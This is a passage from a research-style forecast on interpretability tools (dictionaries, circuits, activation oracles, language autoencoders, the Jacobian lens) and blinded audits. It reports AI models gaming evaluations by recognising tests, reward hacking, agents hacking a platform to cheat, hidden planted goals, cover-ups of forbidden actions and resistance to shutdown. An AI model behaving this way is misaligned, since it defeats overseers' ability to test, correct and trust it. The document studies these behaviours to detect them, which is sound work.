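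Critics also doubt that the results will hold for the inputs that matter most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that a model must learn from its prompt, and asks whether an explanation reveals more than reading the prompt would. This is a reasonable demand, because neurons in BERT had seemed to change meaning from one collection of texts to another.

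Others question how much the findings matter. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Potts considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, because a researcher can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

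Individual neurons in large language models are probably much easier to interpret than researchers believed in 2023, but there is no good evidence that this makes larger networks easier to explain as a whole.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could trace connections between a model's own neurons instead of using a replacement model whose errors hide part of the computation. Arora and colleagues have already found small neuron circuits for simple behaviours. But attribution graphs fail most often when the important step is in the attention layers, and readable neurons don't solve that problem.

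Neurons are a baseline that needs no training, which makes dictionaries less necessary. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A dictionary that only matches these results would not justify the computation it requires.

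### A terabyte of weights and a short explanation

The best-known argument against full explanation comes from Hendrycks and Hiscott's AI Frontiers essay. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that if such a short description were enough, we should be able to build a far simpler model that does the same job. Any summary must therefore leave things out, and it is likely to leave out the rare cases where no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

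One reply is that a long explanation can still be useful if people can search it. Describing each neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model in 20 words would take about 27 million words, or 270 long books. Nobody would read them all, but an auditor could look up the neurons active in a suspicious answer. The text would take up about 160 megabytes, compared with 54 gigabytes for the weights at two bytes each. The descriptions would still leave out most of what the weights determine, including how strongly each neuron affects the others.

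The concern about rare cases is harder to answer, because average scores can hide them. Suppose a model's average error is 2.0, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. If simplifying the model raises that error by 2.9 percent, the average goes up by 0.058. If the whole increase came from 1 percent of the tokens, the error on each of those would rise by 5.8, and the simplified model would give the correct token about 1/330 of the probability the original gave it. A simplified model can therefore look almost perfect on average and still be useless in the rare cases an auditor cares about.

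However, this argument describes a similarity with the past more than a difference, since Thrun's rules for a robot arm had the same problem. The base rate for full explanation already reflects such failures, so the argument lowers it only a little further. It has even less effect on added value, because an auditor can trace one behaviour without compressing the whole model.

### Behaviour spread over long runs

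The old methods usually explained a single decision, such as how a picture was labeled or why a loan was refused. Current models work for hours, sometimes in groups. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Explaining a single token from one model could not account for what those agents did.

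Tracing every token of a long run would take years, and small mistakes would add up. If an explanation predicts each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all 1,000 steps of a 1,000-step run right only 37 percent of the time.

Researchers can reply that only a few steps matter, and that another tool can find them. Goodfire found a clear internal signal of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task) and built probes that detect it in real time. An analyst could then trace circuits only at the moments the probes flag. Circuit analysis would be useful in a supporting role, though much of the success would be due to the probes. Long runs are the strongest reason to lower the probability of full explanation, because full explanation requires success on realistic tasks.

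### Changing architectures

LIME and SHAP work on any model someone can run. Dictionaries and circuit tools depend much more on how a model works inside, so a new architecture could make existing tools useless. Start-ups are developing alternatives to the transformer, and leading companies don't publish the designs of their best models. testingthewaters thinks it's reasonable to expect at least some of the neuron findings to apply to those models, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

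New designs can also make networks easier to understand, as Cammarata found with InceptionV1. Some researchers are trying to do this deliberately. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) added a module for human-understandable concepts to two types of language model and trained them with amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Trends from the small models predicted the error of Steerling, a model with 8 billion weights, to within 0.11, or about 12 percent in the typical probability of a token.

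Built-in concepts like Steerling's would compete with dictionaries trained afterwards, but Steerling is still far smaller than frontier models. Changing architectures therefore make it a little less likely that dictionaries will still be in use in 2028. Circuit analysis is less vulnerable to these changes because its basic procedure of changing a component and measuring the effect works on any network.

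### Reasoning that models don't write down

Reading what a model writes is one of the hardest baselines to beat, but it becomes weaker as models do more of their reasoning internally, as Lindsey reported of Claude Mythos 5.2. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, but its text never mentioned this.

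When models stop writing out their reasoning, a full explanation becomes harder because researchers must reconstruct the missing steps. But any method that can read activations becomes more valuable. Dictionaries and circuits share this advantage with probes and activation translators.

### Direction and strength

The table rates each difference by how much it should change the odds of a claim. "Weak" means a change of less than a quarter, "moderate" a quarter to a half, and "strong" more than half. For example, a claim with a 33 percent probability has odds of 1 to 2. Raising those odds by half makes them 1.5 to 2, which is a probability of 43 percent. The ratings are judgements. They also overlap, since AI agents wrote many of the descriptions that make neurons look readable. Multiplying all the ratings together would therefore count some evidence twice.

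| Difference from the old methods | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can experiment on activations | Raises added value, mainly for circuits | Weak |
| Users are specialists | Raises residual use for both methods | Weak |
| AI agents do much of the labour | Raises added value for circuits | Moderate |
| Neurons may be readable in large models | Raises full explanation and added value for circuits | Moderate |
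| Neurons may be readable in large models | Lowers added value and residual use for dictionaries | Moderate |
| Models are too large for a short account | Lowers full explanation for both methods | Weak, because the base rate already reflects it |
| Behaviour is spread over long runs | Lowers full explanation for both methods | Strong |
| Architectures keep changing | Lowers residual use for dictionaries | Weak |
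| Models leave more reasoning unwritten | Raises added value but lowers full explanation, for both methods | Weak |

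## Are other tools replacing dictionaries and circuits?

A method can fall out of use while it still works, as slide rules did when pocket calculators replaced them in the 1970s. Dictionaries and circuit analysis now face similar competition, partly from the laboratories that developed them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer treat a full account of a network as their main goal. Since late 2025, researchers have introduced three tools that turn activations directly into words.

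### Google DeepMind's change of plan

Smith and seven co-authors, including Nanda, explained Google DeepMind's decision in December 2025. Models had begun to do things worth explaining, such as recognising when they were being tested, but most interpretability methods worked poorly on large models, long reasoning and tool use. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both its own and others'.

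The team was particularly critical of its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had compared SAE designs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active directions, without knowing how much a better score mattered in practice. It learned far more from practical tasks, including those where SAEs did worse than probes. It now wants every project to have such a task, and recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, so a researcher would use a dictionary only after these had failed.

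The team kept SAEs for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks building a dataset for it works better.

The team thinks several obstacles to full reverse-engineering remain unsolved. Models spread concepts over several layers, compensate for components that researchers disable, and work through long sequences of partly random steps. Dictionaries' reconstruction errors show "no signs of going away", and the team sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough at the frontier. The team doesn't rule out the ambitious goal and calls it one bet among several. But it wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and especially values results in the next two to five.

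### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw through

Smith and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering the model. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt to get a direction that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. SAE directions did no better than the direction from this single pair of prompts, although researchers had hoped dictionaries would supply cleaner concepts.

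The true rate could be higher than 8 percent, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because changing activations can itself cause bad behaviour. Smith and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. Even so, the result showed that the original 0 percent was not reassuring. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the team published its new plan, Nanda put this case first among those that had influenced his thinking.

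The case counts against dictionaries even though they did not fail. There is no reason to train a dictionary for a job if a method that needs only two prompts gives equally good results.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team originally set out to decompose networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that models don't put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

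The reasons mostly concern demand for ways to learn what a model was "thinking". Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on that information. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

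According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in some of its production monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of the model under study to do this. A user records activations from the original model and gives them to the oracle along with a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the oracle's activation h at each placeholder becomes

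h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the recorded activation. The formula rescales v to h's length before adding it, so that activations from different sources have a similar influence.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first kind, it answers questions about hidden instructions that the original model received. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it was given. Training takes about 90 GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion weights.

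Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. On a task with encoded instructions, it scored 59 percent against 52 percent. Oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks. On one of the secret-keeping tasks, a method that used no activations did better by having the model complete a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

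An oracle can answer correctly without having found the answer in the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and then answers from that text, as any reader could. For example, when asked whether a model thinks a customer is angry, an oracle that recovers the words "I want a refund now" can answer yes, even if the model never represented the customer's mood. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word isn't in the text.

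The wording of a question can also affect an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted scores by about 10 percent. When they asked one why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names, which were unrelated to the answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

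A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score each description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it:

1. They make two copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns text back into an activation.
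2. They give both copies a head start with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which lists what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each passage. Without this step, the verbaliser produces nonsense.
3. The verbaliser describes a new activation h, and the reconstructor uses only that description to produce an approximation ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

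After the head start, the descriptions typically preserve 30 to 40 percent of the variation in activations. Further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

This procedure doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. They also tested whether a description matched something the model used. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activations. The model's rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

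#### Results from audits

The most useful finding concerned an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The tool helped find the cause of a real flaw, which meets half of the test for added value. The other half is a comparison with investigators who had equal time but no NLA, and nobody ran one.

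NLAs also suggest that models recognise tests more often than they say. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it about the same, as expected if the measure tracks something real. But the measure missed some cases on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where it showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

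Anthropic has also repeated its hidden-goal exercise with AI agents as auditors. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs found the model's underlying motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with under 3 percent for agents with other tools. SAEs brought no reliable improvement, with or without the training data. They had directions for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected them.

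Dictionaries did worse than NLAs in this direct comparison, but the exercise favored NLAs in two ways. First, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept. An NLA at a later layer didn't mention the motive, and auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of the model's training, ordinary search did well and NLAs added nothing.

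#### Invented details and high costs

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For the couplet about the rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no original to compare with claims about what the model was thinking.

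NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and run. The main stage of training for a model with 27 billion weights took 16 GPUs a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of longer transcripts, which are common in audits.

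### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses the same kind of calculation as a saliency map, a gradient, but applies it to activations inside the model. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations h would affect the final layer's activations at the same token and all later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and then compute

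word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation tends to make the model say from its effect in one sentence.

For example, a model that has just read "Michael Jordan" may have retrieved the concept of basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The lens can detect the concept because it includes effects on later words. In a model trained to exploit flaws in a scoring system, the lens produced "reward" and "bias". In safety tests, it produced "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing those concepts sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden.

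*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public assessment that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, is positive about the lens as a source of hypotheses but less so as a way of confirming them. The reviewer questions the suppression experiments because suppressing a concept also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding word, which could itself change what the model does next. The reviewer considers the lens about as useful as SAEs. It probably misses more of the important concepts, but it is easier to use and picks up fewer unimportant ones. Agents with the lens did moderately better than agents with SAEs and about as well as agents with NLAs in some settings, but much worse at explaining language switching and reward hacking.

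The lens also needs little data and compute. The reviewer's group replicated several of the findings on an open model using only 25 prompts. Computing a lens from four prompts for a model with 397 billion weights took eight GPUs about an hour.

The lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and noisy gradients distort the average. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that grouping similar activations and discarding the noisiest groups made the lens more reliable. It is less clear whether the lens beats simple baselines. A reader of the review used it to detect whether a small model had silently followed a hint, where it scored 0.746 against 0.690 for a method based on word counts. That gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for calling the lens better.

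### Contents without mechanisms

All three new tools describe what an activation contains, but none shows how the model computed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't reveal how representations combine across layers or what algorithms a model carries out. Dictionaries used alone have the same limitation, so the new tools compete with dictionaries much more directly than with circuit analysis.

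| Tool | What the user gets | Example of cost | Shows how the model computed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary | Labelled directions | Grows steeply with dictionary size | No |
| Attribution graph | Steps leading to one token | One to two hours of expert time per prompt, plus training a transcoder | Partly |
| Activation oracle | Answer to a question | 90 GPU-hours to train, for 70 billion weights | No |
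| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | 576 GPU-hours for main training stage, for 27 billion weights | No |
| Jacobian lens | Ranked list of words | 8 GPU-hours for a rough version, for 397 billion weights | No |

Circuit analysis may benefit from the new tools. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 had to use it. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph supported this explanation by showing that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's. Researchers could use NLAs, which take fewer resources, to form hypotheses and then test them with circuit analysis, which would spare them from tracing thousands of unimportant tokens.

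### The case for still aiming at complete understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks people have been too quick to declare ambitious interpretability dead. He compares current methods to debugging a program with print messages, which each give a little information but can mislead as a whole. A proper debugger lets programmers see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. People who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, while a method that only seems to work may fail without warning.

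Gao disputes that the ambitious programme lacks ways to measure progress. One measure is the size of the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects used 1,664 channels, 64 in each attention head. In OpenAI's weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity. The newer work also uses a somewhat harder test, which sets disabled parts to their average values over all kinds of text instead of over sentences from the same task.

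Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can devise. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but it also gives researchers a reason to avoid harder tests, which make their results less impressive. He wants the field to reward rigour more and suggests aiming for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1.

One critic replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. The critic added that even a perfect answer to a single question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes it. The critic saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, and noted that self-repair makes even that hard in practice. The critic still wanted most of this research to continue because it may carry over better to very different AI systems. A supporter said that "promising" should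 mean the work could produce something useful after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

Much of this dispute is therefore about how long to wait. Google DeepMind prioritizes results within two to five years, and Gao's next milestone is a model far below today's frontier. Neither position gives reason to expect a full explanation of a frontier model by the end of 2028.

### Old risks in new tools

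Activation oracles, NLAs and the Jacobian lens belong to the same reference class as the old methods. All three turn a network's activations into something a person can understand, people have high hopes for them, and much of the early evidence for them consists of striking examples. Saliency maps were at a similar stage before 2018.

Some risks of the older methods are greater with the new tools. An oracle that recovers the text can give a sensible answer based on the text rather than the model's computation, just as some saliency maps outlined the object in the picture without reflecting what the model had learned. An NLA's verbaliser is a language model, so it has far more capacity than any probe to infer things that the original model never represented. Its fluent prose is also more persuasive than a heat map. Controls with randomised networks and arbitrary labels would be a good test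 of the new tools too.

The new tools had a better start in one respect, because researchers tested them early on audits and compared them with other methods. They could still disappoint, and some users might then return to dictionaries. Anthropic published work on a new kind of SAE in June 2026, a month after introducing NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAEs to check whether NLA descriptions had independent support.

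Competition from other tools mainly weakens the claim that dictionaries add value. Dictionaries now have to outperform NLAs and the Jacobian lens as well as probes, and they did worse than NLAs in an exercise designed to resemble a real audit. The effect on circuit analysis is small and could be positive.

The *residual-use claim* for dictionaries also becomes less likely, but by a smaller amount. None of the four old methods disappeared when rivals arrived, and an SAE can process far more tokens than an NLA can. But probes also take little compute to run, and the Jacobian lens needs very little training. If Anthropic wants a tool in 2028 to scan long transcripts for problems nobody anticipated, a dictionary will no longer be the only candidate.

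## What observations would change the forecast, and by how much?

Researchers and critics have made several predictions about interpretability, but most are hard to score because they don't define words such as "reliably" or "solved". It is better to decide in advance what to measure, what thresholds to use, and how far each result should move the forecast.

### Earlier predictions

In April 2025 Amodei announced Anthropic's goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic has a year left if that means the end of 2027. If it means the start, Anthropic has almost certainly missed the goal, because Lindsey says its newest tools aren't yet dependable enough to be a primary defence. The goal includes no list of problems or detection rate, so Anthropic and its critics could disagree about whether it was met. It also covers every interpretability tool, so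 Anthropic could meet it with probes or natural language autoencoders (NLAs) even if dictionaries and circuits didn't improve.

A critic who attacked the case for interpretability in a 2023 essay later estimated how likely each of the essay's claims was to have been right. The critic was more than 90 percent confident that interpretability was a poor guide to future systems and that reverse-engineering had made little progress, but only 30 to 70 percent confident that nobody could list all of a model's concepts, because SAEs had worked surprisingly well. The critic also admitted being wrong to claim that the world was too uncoordinated for researchers to publish interpretability work safely.

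Some of those verdicts are already out of date. The critic wrote that the 2022 indirect-object circuit was still roughly the best in any language model, but attribution graphs surpassed it in 2025. The critic also complained that nobody had used dictionaries on the largest models, but Anthropic had done so by April 2026. The critic's claim that it is usually better to do a job without interpretability has held up well for dictionaries but not for probes.

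Nanda changed his mind too, telling the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That suggests he has less hope for full explanation and more for added value, though he was talking about the whole field, including probes.

Forecasting markets add little evidence. One question on Manifold, a play-money site, is about the largest annual revenue a single company will get from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. In a copy of the page from September 2025, traders gave a 64 percent chance to at least $10 million. Few people had traded on it, and a company could earn that much from tools that satisfy none of the three claims. Another question's title is about how much of GPT-2 is now understood, but its rules require a broad consensus that researchers understand the model completely. One trader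 pointed out that these are very different.

### From evidence to probability

An observation changes the odds of a claim according to how much likelier it is if the claim is true:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

A probability of 33 percent is odds of 1 to 2. If an observation is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, making that observation raises the odds to 3 to 2, or 60 percent.

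If that observation would raise the forecast, its absence should lower it. Suppose the observation has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. The chance of not seeing it is then 40 percent if the claim is true and 80 percent if it is false, so its absence halves the odds to 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 percent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests choosing what to measure by asking whether success would change your mind about the larger goal. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

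### Eight indicators

In the table, "×3" means that a result triples the odds of the claim, and "÷3" means that it cuts them to a third. The thresholds and multipliers are judgements. The multipliers are largest for results that would nearly settle a claim.

| Indicator | Claim it bears on | Latest value | Result that raises the odds | Result that lowers the odds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
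| 1. Blinded audits with and without the tool | Added value, both methods | SAEs gave little benefit; circuits untested | 10 points above the best baseline on a frontier model: ×4 | No gain in two more studies: ÷2 | End of 2027 |
| 2. Compute-equivalent performance kept when a dictionary replaces one layer | Full explanation, dictionaries | 10% for GPT-4 in 2024 | 50% on a frontier model, with no decline as models grow: ×3 | Under 20%, or a decline as models grow: ÷3 | End of 2027 |
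| 3. Share of prompts with a satisfying circuit | Full explanation, circuits | About 25%, on researchers' own short prompts | 50% of 100 realistic tasks that outsiders chose: ×4 | Under 25% of such tasks: ÷3 | End of 2027 |
| 4. Directions shared between training runs | Full explanation, dictionaries | 30% for Llama 3 8B | 80% on a larger model, with equal accuracy: ×1.5 | Under 30% on a larger model: ÷1.5 | End of 2027 |
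| 5. Margin over dictionaries held close to random directions | Added value, dictionaries | 0.03 on probing, −0.01 on causal editing | 0.10 on both, in a model with over 30 billion weights: ×1.5 | 0.03 or less on both, in such a model: ÷1.5 | End of 2027 |
| 6. A release decision changed by a finding that simpler tools missed | Added value, both methods | No known published case | One documented case: ×5 | No case: ÷1.2 | Mid-2028 |
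| 7. Cost per explained behaviour | Added value, circuits | About six expert hours | Less than twice the baseline's cost, for a better answer: ×2 | More than ten times the baseline's cost: ÷2 | End of 2027 |
| 8. Developers that report using dictionaries in audits or monitoring | Residual use, dictionaries | One, in 2026 | Two during 2027: ×3 | None during 2027: ÷4 | End of 2027 |

The six hours in the seventh row assume that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. At an hour and a half per attempt and one success in four, each satisfying explanation takes 1.5 / 0.25 = 6 hours.

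If nobody publishes a measurement by the date, the odds should stay the same, except for the release decision and reported use, where the absence of a report counts as an observation.

### What a fair audit needs

Blinded audits deserve the most attention because they test added value directly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest so far in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained out most of the models' tendency to confess. In each investigation, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

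With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. This tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of as a conversation. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target. Activation oracles did better, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

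This is limited evidence against dictionaries. Llama 3.3 isn't a frontier model, and the SAE tool covered only 50 general-purpose prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced accurate clues that the agent failed to use. It sometimes didn't use the tool, couldn't separate useful clues from noise, or didn't turn the clues into a hypothesis. A more capable agent or a human expert might learn more from the same dictionary.

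Models trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Tools that helped the auditing agent with the easier models often made it worse on the harder ones. An audit that uses only one kind of planted flaw could therefore favour a tool that would be useless against other kinds.

The dictionary's training text is another possible source of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier study in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents used to plant a hidden goal, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The successful SAE may have mainly been a complicated way to search the documents. A fair audit should keep such documents out of the training text, since a developer wouldn't have a file describing a flaw that arose by accident.

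Auditors' habits can also affect the result. In the NLA study, agents with the whole training corpus did worse than agents with only the first part, which contained the incriminating documents. The agents with the whole corpus seemed to assume that the problem came from later training, and mostly searched there. Comparisons of auditing with and without a tool should therefore use the same auditors and give them the same access to data.

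Finally, researchers would need about 370 independent audits in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 35 to 45 percent at the usual significance level. An exercise with four human teams can't detect such a difference. *AuditBench* ran 896 investigations per tool, but they covered only 14 behaviours, so they provide less information than 896 unrelated audits would.

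### Scores that are easy to raise

Reconstruction accuracy is one of the easiest scores to improve without improving the explanations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows this with an experiment that started a small NLA's training with implausible statements about what the model was thinking. After training, 99.3 percent of the NLA's statements were still implausible, but it rebuilt activations almost as accurately as NLAs that started with sensible statements.

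Dictionaries also reconstruct better when more directions are active at once, so researchers should also report how many are active, along with a test of the labels on new text. The number of directions in a dictionary is an even worse measure. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion. By those figures, Anthropic had found at most 3 percent of the model's concepts, but a team could raise the count by training a larger dictionary full of near-duplicates.

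The share of prompts with a satisfying circuit depends on who chooses the prompts and who judges the circuits. Outsiders should choose the prompts, and researchers should write down what they expect each intervention to do before they try it. Similarly, a team can lower its reported cost per explained behaviour by leaving out failed attempts.

Agreement between runs is harder to fake, but a dictionary can be very stable and still inaccurate. Having several teams explain the same behaviour independently would be more informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a brain-imaging study in which research groups got different results from the same data on the same question. Two runs by one team can't reveal that kind of disagreement, because the team makes the same choices both times.

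Later work can weaken even an honestly reported success. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a well-known experiment that edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had replaced the fact. Later work indicated that the edit had overpowered the old fact instead of removing it. If someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". It would be sensible to apply only half of a multiplier's effect until an independent team has looked for flaws in the result.

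### What laboratories keep to themselves

The release-decision indicator is hard to game but also hard to observe. A developer may not want to disclose how close it came to releasing a flawed model, or which internal signal revealed the flaw. There is also a commercial motive for secrecy, since Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique business advantage. The indicator would be much more informative under a law he proposed, which would require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

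Anthropic has published the most about using dictionaries on its own frontier models. OpenAI's best-known dictionary dates from 2024, and Google DeepMind's large public collection covers its open Gemma models, not Gemini. Because those two companies publish less about such use, a lack of reports from them is weak evidence that they don't use dictionaries. This is why the absence of a release decision lowers the odds so little. The absence of dictionaries from Anthropic's reports would be stronger evidence, because Anthropic has described using them before.

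A published case would need to list the simpler tools the developer tried first. Nanda described investigating a model that resisted being shut down. His team began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused and only trying to finish its task. When they told it that allowing shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance disappeared. If they had begun with a dictionary and found a direction for "unfinished task", they might have credited the dictionary with a discovery that anyone could have made by reading the model's reasoning.

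### Failure or replacement

The second to fifth indicators measure dictionaries and circuits themselves, so bad results there suggest failure. Reported use and relative cost can also get worse because a rival has improved. To tell failure from replacement in an audit, researchers need at least three groups: one with the tool, one with its strongest rival and one with neither. Suppose auditors succeed 35 percent of the time with chat alone, 45 percent with a dictionary and 60 percent with an NLA. Then the dictionary works, but the NLA has replaced it. If the dictionary group also scored 35 percent, the dictionary would have failed at that job regardless of the NLA. The SAE result in *AuditBench* looks more like failure than replacement.

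Individual neurons should be one of the rivals. If most neurons are already readable, as Cammarata argues, the share of prompts with a satisfying circuit could rise while reported dictionary use falls. Tigges and colleagues set a good example by naming three findings that would have counted against neurons, including descriptions too vague to predict when a neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap organised their study around three existing objections to neurons.

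### A worked update

The claim that dictionaries will prove their added value by the end of 2028 starts at 33 percent, or odds of 0.5 to 1. The *AuditBench* result is the first piece of evidence used here to illustrate the update. Suppose a result this poor had a 45 percent chance if the claim is true and a 75 percent chance if it is false. The 45 percent is fairly high because the agent was small and the target wasn't a frontier model. The ratio is 45/75 = 0.6, so the odds fall to 0.3 to 1, or 23 percent.

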